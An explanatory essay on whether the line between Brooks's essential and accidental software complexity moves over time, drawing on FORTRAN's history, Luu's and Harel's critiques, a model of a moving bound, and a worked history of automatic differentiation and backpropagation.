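# The moving boundary between essential and accidental complexity

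## What did Brooks mean by essential and accidental complexity?

Essential and accidental complexity are software engineering terms for two kinds of difficulty in building a program. Essential complexity belongs to the task itself and would remain whatever tools the builders used. Accidental complexity comes from the tools currently in use, such as an awkward programming language or a slow machine, and better tools can remove it. The terms come from *No Silver Bullet* (1986), by Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina. Brooks argued that a tool that removes only accidental difficulty can save no more than the time spent on that difficulty, and that by 1986 this was too small a share of the work for any such tool to speed it up dramatically.

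That answer depends on where the line between essential and accidental complexity falls and whether it stays there. The standing objection is that the line moves, because people have automated work they once considered skilled judgment. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs adjust themselves to data, provides three examples. How much these weaken Brooks's argument depends on what he meant by "essential", and he was less settled on that than his two terms might suggest.

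### The borrowing from Aristotle

Brooks took the terms "essential" and "accidental" from Aristotle. In the notes to the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book of essays on software projects, Brooks (1995) cites a dictionary definition of an accident as a quality that a thing has through outside causes rather than by its own nature. For example, being wet today is an accident of a dog because it isn't part of the dog's nature. The term doesn't imply chance or misfortune, and Brooks later offered "incidental" as a closer word. In software, the essence is the difficulties inherent in the nature of software, and the accidents are the difficulties that attend its production today but are not inherent.

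Brooks saw a program as primarily a construct of interlocking concepts, made up of sets of data, relations among the data, algorithms (step-by-step procedures) and function calls. The construct stays the same however the programmer writes it down. In a payroll program, the rules about who earns overtime and the order of deductions belong to the construct, while the programming language's punctuation and the handling of the machine's memory belong to its representation. Brooks held that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing the construct. He granted that programmers still make syntax errors, but wrote that these "are fuzz compared to the conceptual errors in most systems".

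He gave four properties that make the construct hard: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility.

Brooks used "complexity" to mean that no two parts of a program are alike, at least above the level of single statements, because programmers merge similar parts into one subroutine. A bigger program therefore has more distinct parts, and in most cases their interactions grow much faster than the size of the program. Nobody can list all the states such a system may enter, let alone understand them, and Brooks traced unreliability, late schedules and the difficulty of replacing staff to this fact. Physicists can use simplified models because the details they ignore are not essential to the phenomenon. Programmers often can't do the same, because the details are an essential part of the software.

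Conformity is the need to fit interfaces that other people and institutions have designed. These interfaces differ only because different people designed them. Brooks called this complexity arbitrary but still classed it as essential, since no redesign of the software alone can simplify it away. It counts as essential only because the programmer has to take the outside world as given.

Changeability comes from success, because users who like a program try it on cases at the edge of its original purpose and ask for more, and because a useful program outlives the machine it was first written for. Invisibility means that software has no natural picture. A floor plan shows a building, but a program's structure consists of several overlapping networks (control flow, data flow, dependencies, order in time and name scope), none of which exists in physical space. Without a picture, designers lose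 a powerful aid to thought and find it harder to explain a design to each other.

### The three advances that had removed accidents

Brooks then looked back at the three steps that had helped programmers most, and argued that all of them had removed accidental difficulty only.

High-level languages were the most important advance. They let a programmer write in terms of operations, data types and sequences instead of bits, registers and channels, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Time-sharing let many people use one computer interactively, instead of handing in a job and waiting for the result as they had with batch processing. Unified programming environments such as Unix and Interlisp supplied common file formats, shared libraries and ways to feed one program's output into another, which made it practical to combine tools that could always have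 worked together in principle.

Each of these has a limit. A language can at most provide every construct the programmer has in mind. People don't notice delays shorter than about 100 milliseconds, so making a computer respond faster than that doesn't help them. In programming environments, Brooks thought, the problems most worth solving had been solved first. He believed that earlier tools had already removed most of the accidental difficulty.

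Brooks judged the new candidates of the 1980s by the same standard. Ada, a much-praised programming language, was one more high-level language, and the big transition to such languages had already happened. Object-oriented programming, which organizes a program around types of data and their operations, could bring a tenfold gain only if the unnecessary type specification still left in programming languages made up nine-tenths of the work of design. "I doubt it," he wrote. He was also skeptical of artificial intelligence, because the hard thing about building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it", and making expression easier could bring only marginal gains.

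### The productivity equation and the bound

The arithmetic behind these verdicts is short. Brooks wrote the time that a task takes as a sum over its component activities, each counted by how often it occurs and how long it lasts:

time of task = Σ (frequency)ᵢ × (time)ᵢ

Sort the terms of the sum into accidental ones, which add up to A, and essential ones, which add up to E. The whole task takes T = A + E, and the accidental share is a = A/T. A perfect tool would bring A down to zero and leave E untouched, so the task would now take E = (1 − a)T. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

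T / E = 1 / (1 − a)

Brooks gave the result only for an accidental share of nine-tenths, but the results for other shares follow from his equation. If half of a 100-day project is accidental, a perfect tool leaves 50 days of work, and the project goes twice as fast. If 90% is accidental, it leaves 10 days, and the project goes ten times as fast. Real tools do worse. If a is the accidental share and a tool speeds up that part k times, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k) times as fast. With a share of one half and k = 10, that is about 1.8 times as fast.

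The formula can also be applied to past gains. If high-level languages made programmers five times as productive only by removing accidents, then accidents must have taken at least 80% of their time before. The bound is compatible with such large gains, but it implies that each one leaves less for the next tool of the same sort to remove.

The derivation assumes that every piece of work is either essential or accidental, but not both, since otherwise the share a has no definite value. It also assumes that the essential time stays the same when the accidents are removed. Brooks's own account of time-sharing casts doubt on this second assumption. He observed that slow turnaround made programmers forget the details of what they had been thinking, and at worst lose their grasp of the whole system. A faster machine therefore saved them some thinking as well as waiting. The formula still holds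 if this repeated thinking is counted as accidental, but then not all thinking is essential.

The bound is also narrower than readers sometimes assume, because it applies only to the gains from attacking accidental complexity. Brooks did not use "essential" to mean irreducible, and he recommended several ways to reduce the conceptual work itself: buying a finished product instead of building one, trying out prototypes with the client to find out what the client needs, growing a system in small working steps, and training great designers. Buying a finished product eliminates most of the construction work, including the essential part.

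In 1986, Brooks forecast that no single development, in technology or in management technique, would by itself promise "even one order-of-magnitude improvement within a decade" in programmers' productivity or in the reliability or simplicity of their programs. He did expect many innovations together, with disciplined effort, to yield that tenfold gain. He also claimed, without a time limit, that the nature of software made it unlikely that there would ever be a silver bullet. The equation supports the forecast about productivity, given his belief that conceptual work already took most of the time. It measures only time, so the forecasts about reliability and simplicity have to rest on the four properties.

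### The restatement of 1995

Nine years later, Brooks (1995) answered his critics in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*, a new chapter for the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*. These critics included the computer scientist David Harel, who had imagined the original essay appearing in 1952. Brooks kept his position but restated its terms, using the writer Dorothy Sayers's division of creative work into forming the concepts, implementing them in a real medium, and interacting with users in real use. He now defined essence as "the mental crafting of the conceptual construct" and accident as the process of implementing it, and he applied neither label to the interaction with users.

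On this reading, the argument depends on what Brooks called a question of fact, namely what fraction of the total effort goes into representing the concepts accurately and what fraction into crafting them. Fixing errors can belong to either part, because failing to foresee an exceptional case is a conceptual flaw, while a mistake in allocating memory is a representational one. Brooks put the accidental part at "about half or less" of the total, which by the formula caps the gain from a perfect tool at a factor of two. He presented the figure only as an opinion, said that measurement could in principle settle it, and noted that nobody had told him, in print or in private, that the share was as high as nine-tenths.

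*Software tasks* (Glass, Vessey and Conger, 1992) reports two exploratory studies of how much software work is intellectual, meaning non-routine, and how much is clerical. In one, highly experienced raters classified lists of software tasks. In the other, the researchers used videotape and protocol analysis to time novice systems analysts as they worked out the requirements for a system. Intellectual work outweighed clerical work by 4 to 1, both in the number of tasks and in the time spent. Brooks mentioned the result in his notes, along with an earlier study of program maintenance that found nearly the same split, and added that he knew of no attempt to measure the whole job.

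If clerical work and accidental work were the same thing, a share of 20% would cap the gain at a factor of 1.25. But there are good reasons not to rely on that number. The timings come from novices, and from the stage of a project that Brooks considered the hardest conceptually, where one would expect thought to dominate. Counting tasks also doesn't measure the hours they take. More importantly, Glass and colleagues asked whether a task takes non-routine thought, not whether it would still exist with better tools, which is what the 1986 definition depends on.

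### Two tests for what is essential

Brooks gave two tests for what is essential. The first is whether a difficulty is inherent in the task. He repeated this test in 1995, telling a critic that the essential difficulties lie in the functions that people have to design and build "at any time, by any method". The second is whether people do the work by thinking, as the phrase "mental crafting" implies. He switched between the tests as if they always gave the same result.

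Essential difficulties often take more thought than accidental ones. Deciding what a payroll program should do about an employee who changes jobs in mid-month takes thought, and no tool removes the question. Correcting a misplaced semicolon takes almost no thought, and the difficulty comes from the notation. But a programmer who spends a morning rebuilding a train of thought after a slow batch run is thinking hard about an accidental difficulty, since a faster machine would have prevented it. It also seems possible for an essential difficulty to be dull clerical labour, as when a client's old numbering scheme forces someone to enter thousands of arbitrary codes.

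Brooks's own division between essence and accident is unsteady when it comes to algorithms. In 1986 he listed them among the concepts that make up the essence of a program. In 1995 he wrote that much of a program's complexity comes from "the implementation itself", and gave its data structures and algorithms as examples. The same chapter equates accident with the process of implementation. Perhaps he meant that choosing an algorithm is conceptual and coding it is not, but he did not say so, and much skilled work falls between the two.

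*Essential vs. Accidental Properties*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two senses of "essential". An essential property can be one that a thing must have, or one that describes what the thing is. Socrates must be such that 2 + 2 = 4, but this does not describe what he is. Brooks's phrase "by any method" fits the first sense, and his description of a program as a construct of concepts fits the second. When he talks of mental crafting, he also makes a claim about the labour of producing the program, which needs a separate argument. A program may well be entirely conceptual, but it does not follow that a person has to think up every part of it.

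The bound needs a single value for a, the accidental share, but the two tests can give different values. Moseley and Marks (2006), in *Out of the Tar Pit*, kept Brooks's division but applied only a strict version of the first test. They defined essential complexity as whatever is inherent in the problem as the users see it, and counted everything else as accidental, including complexity that comes from the need for speed or from a poor language. Under this definition, much of programmers' hard thinking is accidental, so Moseley and Marks rejected Brooks's premise that most of the complexity left in present-day systems is essential. Their disagreement with Brooks may be partly about the facts of software, but it is also partly about the definition, and measuring hours more carefully would not settle that part.

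The gap between the tests is easy to see in machine learning, but describing it requires four terms. In training, a program adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, to reduce the model's errors on example data. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the error changes when each parameter changes slightly, and the program uses it to determine which way to adjust the parameters. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. An architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections in a neural network, a model made of many simple connected units.

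A simple model might have one parameter, w, and predict wx from an input x. If the right answer is y, the squared error is (wx − y)², and anyone who knows some calculus can derive its gradient, 2x(wx − y). For x = 3, y = 12 and w = 2, the gradient is −36, so a slight increase in w lowers the error. For a model with many parameters in many layers, deriving the gradient by hand is long, skilled work and easy to get wrong. That work is essential by the test of thinking. By the test of inherence, it becomes accidental as soon as another method produces the same numbers, because this kind of training requires the gradient but doesn't require a person to derive it.

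## Has the line moved before, and what happens to the bound if it moves?

People had handed skilled work to machines before they automated the derivation of gradients. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote almost everything in machine language, the numerical codes of one particular computer, or in assembly language, which gives those codes short names. By the end of the decade, a compiler, a program that turns formulas into machine instructions, could do much of this work for them. If programmers in 1952 had counted that work as essential, an essay like Brooks's written then would have set a limit that programmers passed within a few years.

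### An essay imagined in 1952

David Harel used this possibility to argue against trying to separate essence from accident at all. In *Biting the Silver Bullet* (1992), he imagined *No Silver Bullet* appearing in 1952 with the same propositions. As he described the period, programmers wrote one-person programs for limited tasks, equivalent to 100 to 200 lines in a modern language, and with the tools they had, even these often failed or came in late. Over the next 25 years, the failures and delays in such programs fell by an order of magnitude, so a claim in 1952 that mostly essential difficulty remained would have been wrong.

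The argument is a reductio ad absurdum. It applies Brooks's reasoning to 1952 and reaches a conclusion that later events showed to be false. To answer it, Brooks had to show that 1952 differed from 1986 in a relevant way, and he tried to do so in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*.

His main reply was that the 1986 essay starts from a historical claim, that accidental difficulties "grossly dominated" the essential ones in the 1950s but no longer did. Nobody could have written this in 1952, when tools had hardly begun to remove accidental difficulties. Brooks thought one could "hardly imagine" anyone then denying that they caused a major part of the effort. On this view, the essay's conclusion follows only once the accidental share has fallen below nine-tenths, which it had not in 1952.

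Brooks also said that Harel had the period wrong. In 1952 a Univac computer was already processing the 1950 census, with a complex program written by about eight people. By 1955 people were building business programs that took 50 to 100 man-years. In 1956 a General Electric appliance plant in Louisville had a payroll system of more than 80,000 words, and by 1957 an air-defence system with 75,000 instructions was running at 30 sites.

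Most of these examples come from after 1952, so they correct Harel's picture of the decade more than his picture of that year. They also don't affect his main point, because people had to translate programs into machine code by hand whether the programs were large or small. They do give Brooks some evidence of continuity. A payroll system in 1956 presumably had to follow arbitrary rules that other people had made, and to change when the rules changed, and compilers have not removed either requirement.

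The reply about accidental difficulty is stronger, but it depends on a guess about what people in 1952 would have said about their own work.

### What programmers of the 1950s thought of their craft

John Backus led the IBM team that built the compiler for FORTRAN, one of the first high-level languages. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus (1976) described a job full of obstacles that the machines had created. The SSEC, a computer from around 1950, could store only 150 words. It read its instructions and data from punched paper tapes, which the operators glued into loops. During one calculation, an error kept appearing and disappearing and went unexplained for a long time. Then someone pulled out the tape and found that it formed a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist, so the machine was reading every number backwards on every second pass. Finding the fault took thought, but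 the fault had nothing to do with the problem the program was meant to solve.

Backus recalled that programmers enjoyed all this. He called programming in the early 1950s a "black art". Nobody could read existing programs well enough to adapt them, so programmers started each new problem from scratch, using their own private techniques. In a conference talk, Backus added that each programmer had "inscrutable tricks" for making programs fast. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described Amsterdam similarly in *The Humble Programmer*. He started work as a programmer in the spring of 1952, and about three years later his boss agreed with him that programming was not yet much of a discipline.

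These programmers drew their own line between the parts of hand coding they saw as drudgery and the parts they saw as a skill no program could match. According to Backus, they wanted simple mechanical aids for the clerical part of the job, and they got them. But many had come to think of themselves as a priesthood, and they met more ambitious plans with hostility and derision. They thought it a "foolish and arrogant dream" that any mechanical process could perform the feats of invention that an efficient program required.

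In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) wrote that programmers "rightly" regarded their work as a complex, creative art. He added that much of their effort went into overcoming the computers' shortcomings, such as the lack of built-in arithmetic for very large and very small numbers and of index registers, which help a program step through a list. This work was essential by the test of thinking, but much of it was accidental by the test of inherence, since it disappeared with better machines and better compilers.

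Programmers also had sensible reasons to doubt that a machine could write efficient programs. The automatic programming systems of the time slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, and computers were expensive. J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had the first algebraic compiler running at MIT by January 1954, but it too cut the machine's speed about tenfold, and other programmers mostly ignored it. Even an article that Laning co-wrote for a symposium that May gave the system less than 3 of its 28 pages. Experience with slow systems like these, and their own struggles to organize loops, convinced programmers that nobody could automate efficient programming.

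FORTRAN proved them wrong after about three years of work. Backus and his colleague Irving Ziller began around January 1954, the team grew to nine principal planners and programmers, and the finished compiler produced programs that competed with hand-coded ones and were often more efficient. Ziller and Robert Nelson devised general methods for analysing loops, so that the compiler could move a calculation out of an inner loop, which runs many times, into an outer one. Sheldon Best found a way to allocate the index registers according to how often each part of the program was likely to run. These methods had to be invented only once, because the compiler could then apply them to other programs. The team had predicted in 1954 that FORTRAN might use long, complex techniques that a human coder "would have neither the time nor inclination" to apply, and Backus later judged that this had come true.

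Backus's figures support Brooks's claim that the accidental burden was heavy. In 1954 the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging together accounted for as much as three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer. Not all of that cost was accidental, but a very large share of it could have been.

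His testimony gives less support to the idea that nobody in 1952 could have missed this. Even in 1955 and 1956, Backus wrote, there was "little awareness" that programming methods were the most costly obstacle to the growth of computing. Of the 21 articles in the 1955 volume of the *Journal of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, only three dealt with general-purpose programming aids. A programmer of the time would probably have agreed that the machine caused most of the trouble, but denied that any tool could remove it. Under Brooks's definition, whatever the machine causes is removable. Harel's imaginary author, who says clerical aids have done their job and only invention is left, therefore seems more plausible than Brooks allowed.

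Backus called his impressions "definitely biased", and he was on the side that won. He had also misremembered where FORTRAN's algebraic notation came from. For years he credited a demonstration of Laning and Zierler's compiler, until a letter he had written in May 1954 showed that the project was well under way before the demonstration. His account does have some support from the time. In a 1954 article that he quotes, J. H. Brown and John Carr reported that many professional users strongly opposed even the use of decimal numbers, because they did not want to turn the work over to "the uninitiated". That is good evidence of professional pride, but weaker evidence that they thought no machine could ever do the job.

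One detail in Backus's account favours Brooks. In May 1954, Backus and Harlan Herrick wrote that a programmer might reasonably want to supply only the formulas for solving a problem, and perhaps a plan for moving data between kinds of storage, and leave the rest to the machine. FORTRAN later gave programmers something close to this. At least two people therefore drew the line in roughly the right place before the tool existed, though most of their colleagues drew it elsewhere.

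### Tasks that nobody attempts yet

Harel's objection concerns work that people already did by hand. In *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), the software engineer Dan Luu also considers work that people have not thought of doing. Luu argues that nobody can state the bound correctly without knowing the future, because any estimate of the accidental share leaves out two things.

The formula already assumes a perfect tool, so it doesn't require anyone to foresee tools that nobody has built. But someone has to decide first which work is accidental, and calling work essential in the strict sense means claiming that no possible tool would remove it. Luu thinks Brooks made such claims by looking through the kinds of tools he knew and judging each one useless or having little left to offer, and lists several of these judgments that proved wrong.

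The other is the tasks that nobody attempts because their accidental difficulty is too great. These tasks never enter the average, and often people don't even think of them as tasks. Suppose a firm would benefit from ten programs, each with one day of essential work. Five also need one day of accidental work, and the other five need 999. The firm writes only the five easy ones, so an observer finds that half of its work is accidental and concludes that better tools could at most double its speed. Across all ten programs, the accidental share is 5,000 days out of 5,010, and the bound is a factor of 501.

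Luu illustrates the argument with two tasks from an ordinary job. The simpler one was to collect logs, the records that running programs produce, from many machines and classify their contents. A script copied the files in parallel, and a short Rust program parsed them using an existing pattern-matching library. Luu estimates that in 1986 the copying script would have taken more than ten times as long to write, and that parsing without such a library would have taken at least an hour instead of a few minutes. Even in 2020, nearly all the remaining work was accidental. The task would have been trivial if the company's central logging had worked slightly differently, and a standard search tool could have done the parsing if the log format had been more uniform.

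The larger task was to query a data store, on the order of 100 petabytes, that recorded how efficiently the company's software used its computers, and to plot the results. Each query used about a year of processor time but finished within minutes because many processors shared the work. Luu estimated that the same query in 1986 would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers. By one count, the manufacturer made only 27. A programmer at a consumer software company would not have considered such a query. The modern version was still full of accidental difficulty, because Luu had to keep in mind over a hundred details of the query system and over a hundred more of the plotting library. Luu found it "unbelievable" that essential complexity made up more than 1% of the total, and thought the share was arguably zero for some queries.

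An essential share of 1% would allow a hundredfold speed-up, whereas Brooks's 1995 estimate of one half allowed a doubling. Luu says that one counterexample is enough. It is enough to refute the claim that no programming task is more than nine-tenths accidental, and it answers Brooks's remark that nobody had put the share so high. But Brooks was estimating a share of the total effort that goes into software, and two tasks from one engineer cannot establish that. Both tasks involve analyzing a company's operational data with general-purpose tools, where dealing with the tools probably takes an unusually large share of the time. A programmer who spends months working out pension rules with a client might find that most of the work is essential. Luu's 1% and Brooks's half are also both impressions rather than measurements.

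Different definitions also explain part of the gap between the two figures. Luu counts an awkward log format as accidental because the company could have chosen a better one, whereas Brooks counted interfaces that other people impose as essential. Whether the log format is essential then depends on whether the programmer can get the colleagues responsible for it to change it. The hundreds of details about the query system and the plotting library raise the same problem as hand coding did, since remembering and combining them is mental work about tools.

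The argument about unattempted tasks doesn't depend on the 1%. Berry (2008), who agrees with Brooks that there is no silver bullet, supports the argument in *The Software Engineering Silver Bullet Conundrum* with the example of graphical user interfaces. When programmers had to draw every window and button themselves, few people built programs with interactive graphics, and clients asked for command lines instead. The X Window System then made a library of ready-made parts widely available, and people began to conceive of programs they had previously ignored as impossible. Berry concludes that a very good tool soon stops looking like one, because it makes a class of hard problems easy and programmers move on to problems just beyond its reach, where it gives them no special advantage.

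If Berry is right, programmers can keep finding that most of their work is hard thinking even as any given task gets much faster. Berry believes that compilers, debuggers, testing tools and similar advances have together raised productivity more than tenfold, but gives no measurement. So even if surveys of current work kept finding the same essential share, the line could have moved, with programmers taking on new difficult work as fast as machines took over the old.

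### The bound with a moving line

A small calculation shows what a moving line does to the bound. Take a job that requires 100 days of human work, all of which people count as essential at the start. If the line never moves, no tool that removes only accidental difficulty can shorten the job at all. Suppose instead that in each period, half of the remaining essential work becomes mechanizable, and that machines do this work s times as fast as people. After n periods, people still do a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the original job, and machines do the rest in 1/s of the time it used to take. As a fraction of the original time, the job now takes

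2⁻ⁿ + (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)/s

and the speed-up is 1 divided by this amount. With s = 10, the first four periods go as follows.

| Periods | Human days | Machine days | Total days | Overall speed-up | Gain in this period | Bound for this period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 8.75 | 21.25 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

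The last column applies Brooks's formula afresh in each period, after the line has moved. It gives the speed-up from a tool that removes all the accidental work, including the machine time left over from earlier periods. The gain in each period stays under that period's bound, but the overall speed-up passes the first period's bound of 2 during the second period and keeps growing towards 10. The first row also fits Brooks's estimate that about half the work was accidental. That estimate could have been right without giving him a basis for a limit on what tools would achieve over several decades.

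Several of the model's assumptions favour Harel and Luu. It keeps the job the same, whereas Berry expects people to move on to harder jobs, in which case the gain is more ambitious software instead of saved days. It also ignores the work that mechanizing creates. If a person has to spend one day checking the results for every ten days of work handed over, the speed-up after three periods falls from 4.7 to 3.3, and its upper limit falls from 10 to 5. Machine speed also matters increasingly. By the fourth period the machines take longer than the people, and from then on a faster machine helps more than moving the line again.

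The most important assumption is that the line never stops moving. If a fifth of the original job is work that no machine will ever take over, even perfect tools can make the job only five times as fast, and tools that speed up the rest tenfold (s = 10) make it about 3.6 times as fast. This is Brooks's bound applied to the permanent core of the job instead of to everything people count as essential today. The line's past movement shows that this core is smaller than people once thought, but not that it is zero.

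Brooks gave a reason for expecting a large core. Steve Lukasik of Northrop, a physicist by training, had written to him that "yesterday's complexity is tomorrow's order". Physicists had explained the disorderly motion of molecules with the kinetic theory of gases, and Lukasik asked why software should be different. Brooks answered that a physicist can describe a gas statistically, but a programmer must specify every detail of a system exactly, and that details produced by many people without coordination are unlikely to follow general rules. This is a good reason to doubt that a theory will make software simple, but a weaker reason to doubt mechanization, because a machine can work through details one at a time without a unifying theory, as the FORTRAN compiler did with index registers.

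Even if the core is small, the bound can still be useful for forecasts over periods too short for the line to move much. Harel complained that Brooks had looked only ten years ahead, too short a time to expect much improvement. Brooks replied that nobody predicts well beyond a decade, that the sellers of new methods had all promised quick results, and that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical". If half the work is accidental, removing it can at most double productivity, so most of a tenfold gain would have to come from the essential side, either through the methods Brooks recommended for attacking it or through movement of the line. Luu reads the remark more harshly, arguing that if at most nine-tenths of the work was accidental and 40 years were enough to remove it, then by 2026 no tool could improve productivity further, which Luu calls absurd. That conclusion follows only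 if the line stays where it is and nobody reduces the essential work by other means.

In the model, machines ten times as fast as people never quite produce a tenfold gain. Machines a hundred times as fast produce one after the essential work has halved about three and a half times. Brooks said no single development promised a tenfold gain within a decade. To reach one in that time, the essential work would have to halve about every three years. At one halving per decade, it would take about 35 years.

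Nobody has measured how fast the line moves. In 1995 Brooks collected a few opinions on the gains so far. Capers Jones, who studied software productivity, believed that structured methods had brought a threefold gain between equivalent programs written ten years apart. The consultant Ed Yourdon saw people getting fivefold gains from workstations and software tools, while another consultant, Tom DeMarco, had not seen any organization achieve a tenfold one. None of these figures separates movement of the line from the removal of difficulties that everyone already considered accidental. FORTRAN shows that a prized skill can go from essential to accidental within a few years, but one case is weak evidence about the average. The pace greatly affects even short forecasts. If the essential work halves every ten years, a two-year forecast that treats the line as fixed will underestimate the possible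 speed-up by at most about 15%. If it halves every year and machines do the work ten times as fast, the same forecast will be too low by a factor of three.

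## How did deriving gradients by hand become a machine's job?

Deriving gradients is the clearest of the three machine learning cases, because programs now produce the same numbers that researchers used to work out on paper. Its well-documented dates also show that decades can pass between a method's invention and its general use.

### The work on paper

A researcher with a new model first wrote its error as a formula, then used calculus to find how the error depended on each parameter. Suppose the model computes z = wx + b from an input x and predicts σ(z), where σ is a smooth function. If the right answer is t, the squared error is ½(σ(z) − t)². The chain rule, which multiplies the rates of change along a sequence of steps, gives the derivative with respect to w as (σ(z) − t) · σ′(z) · x. Each further layer adds more factors. The researcher had to repeat this derivation for every kind of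 parameter, turn the formulas into code and pass the code to a standard optimization procedure.

A program with a dropped factor or a wrong sign in its gradient formula can still run, so researchers checked their formulas against finite differences. They increased one parameter by a tiny amount, ran the model again, and divided the change in the error by the change in the parameter. If the result was far from the formula's value, there was a mistake somewhere.

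*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) says that researchers introducing new models spent "considerable effort" deriving derivatives by hand. The paper doesn't estimate the hours, so this case provides no figure for the accidental share of effort in Brooks's bound.

### Three ways for a computer to differentiate

Finite differences can replace the derivation as well as check it. This method, called numerical differentiation, is easy to program, but each gradient needs at least one extra run of the model per parameter, so a model with a million parameters would need at least a million extra runs. The result is also approximate. A large step gives the average slope over an interval instead of the slope at a point, while a very small step makes the computer subtract two nearly equal numbers, which loses significant digits.

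Symbolic differentiation, which programs such as Mathematica perform, applies the rules of calculus to a formula and returns another formula. The result is exact but can become enormous. The derivative of a product f·g is f′·g + f·g′, which repeats parts of the original, and the repetition compounds when f or g is itself a product. Baydin and colleagues illustrate this by repeatedly replacing a value v with 4v(1 − v). Starting from x, three replacements give 64x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)²(1 − 8x + 8x²)², which fits on a line, but its unsimplified derivative is a sum of four long products.

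Automatic differentiation avoids both problems by working with numbers instead of formulas, one elementary operation at a time. Any numerical program performs a sequence of additions, multiplications, sines, logarithms and other operations with known derivatives. The tool computes the numerical derivative of each operation and combines them by the chain rule. The answer is exact up to rounding. The method also handles loops and branches, because it needs only the operations that the program carried out.

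### One function, forwards and backwards

*Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2014) works through the function f(x₁, x₂) = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at the point (2, 5). A computer evaluates it in five steps, v₁ to v₅. The table shows each step's value and the derivatives that the two versions of automatic differentiation, forward mode and reverse mode, compute for it.

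| Step | Value | Forward, for x₁ | Forward, for x₂ | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| x₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.716 |
| v₁ = ln x₁ | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| v₂ = x₁ · x₂ | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| v₃ = sin x₂ | −0.959 | 0 | 0.284 | −1 |
| v₄ = v₁ + v₂ | 10.693 | 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| v₅ = v₄ − v₃ | 11.652 | 5.5 | 1.716 | 1 |

Forward mode computes derivatives alongside the values, going down the table. Each number in the column for x₁ shows how fast that step changes when x₁ changes. The column starts with 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With respect to x₁, the derivative of ln x₁ is 1/x₁, which is 0.5, and the derivative of x₁ · x₂ is x₂, which is 5. These add up to 5.5, and the sine contributes nothing because it doesn't depend on x₁. The program has to go down the table again to get the derivative with respect to x₂.

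Reverse mode first evaluates the function, storing the values, and then works up the table once to get both derivatives. Each number in the last column is how fast the final result changes as that step's value changes. The bottom number is 1 because the result changes one for one with itself. Since v₅ = v₄ − v₃, the number for v₄ is 1 and the number for v₃ is −1. Both v₁ and v₂ feed into v₄ by addition, so they get 1 as well. The input x₂ affects the result through both the product and the sine. It contributes 1 × 2 through the product and −1 × cos 5, or −0.284, through the sine, for a total of 1.716. The input x₁ contributes 1 × 0.5 through the logarithm and 1 × 5 through the product, for a total of 5.5.

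A finite-difference check agrees. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.001 raises the function by about 0.0054999, a ratio of 5.4999.

### Why the backward pass is cheap

Forward mode needs one pass for each input, and reverse mode needs one for each output. In training a model, the inputs are its millions or billions of parameters, and the only output is the error. The backward pass can therefore compute the error's sensitivity to each intermediate step once and reuse it for every parameter that affects the error through that step.

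Matching each operation in the evaluation with its counterpart in the backward pass shows how much computation a gradient takes. A multiplication u = a · b takes one multiplication to evaluate. The backward pass adds two more, multiplying the sensitivity of u by b to get the contribution for a, and by a to get the one for b. The total is three multiplications instead of one, however many inputs the whole function has. Other elementary operations also take a small, fixed amount of work, so the total is a small multiple of the work for one evaluation. Baydin and colleagues put the multiple below 6 in theory and typically at 2 to 3. The exact limit depends on which operations one counts.

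They also timed the methods on a formula from fluid physics. With 50 variables, numerical differentiation took 28.6 times as long as evaluating the formula, forward mode 7.7 times, and reverse mode 1.96 times. The ratio for reverse mode stayed close to 2 as the number of variables rose from 8 to 50.

Reverse mode needs more memory in exchange. The backward pass uses the intermediate values in the opposite order from the one in which they were computed, so the program has to store them or compute them again.

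### From 1964 to the 2010s

Robert Wengert, at General Electric in Syracuse, described a working form of forward-mode differentiation in a two-page paper. *A Simple Automatic Derivative Evaluation Program* (Wengert, 1964) described a library of FORTRAN subroutines, each of which returned the value of an elementary function and its derivative. The user wrote the function to be differentiated as a series of calls to these subroutines and did not have to derive anything by hand. Wengert recommended the method where deriving formulas was "laborious" and for finding errors in programs that already contained hand-derived formulas.

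Other researchers quickly noticed Wengert's method. In *Wengert's numerical method for partial derivatives, orbit determination and quasilinearization* (1965), Bellman, Kagiwada and Kalaba welcomed it because it let people treat large systems of equations that they "might not otherwise" attempt. These systems are an early example of the unattempted tasks that Luu and Berry describe. But Wengert's program needed a separate pass for every input, so it would have been impractical for a model with a million parameters.

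Reverse mode has several inventors. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, traces versions of it to chemical engineering and circuit design in the 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, had the idea in 1970. He wanted to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, and did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients. In 1980 Bert Speelpenning produced what Baydin and colleagues regard as the first truly automatic implementation, a program that took another program as input and generated the code for its derivatives.

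Neural network researchers arrived at the same mathematics separately, under the name backpropagation. Paul Werbos described it in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. In *Automatic Differentiation*, a talk on the history of the subject, Pearlmutter (2016) classed their work as the manual transformation of a calculation, unlike Speelpenning's program, which transformed other programs. After 1986, people who trained neural networks had an efficient method for computing gradients, but most still applied it by hand to each new model.

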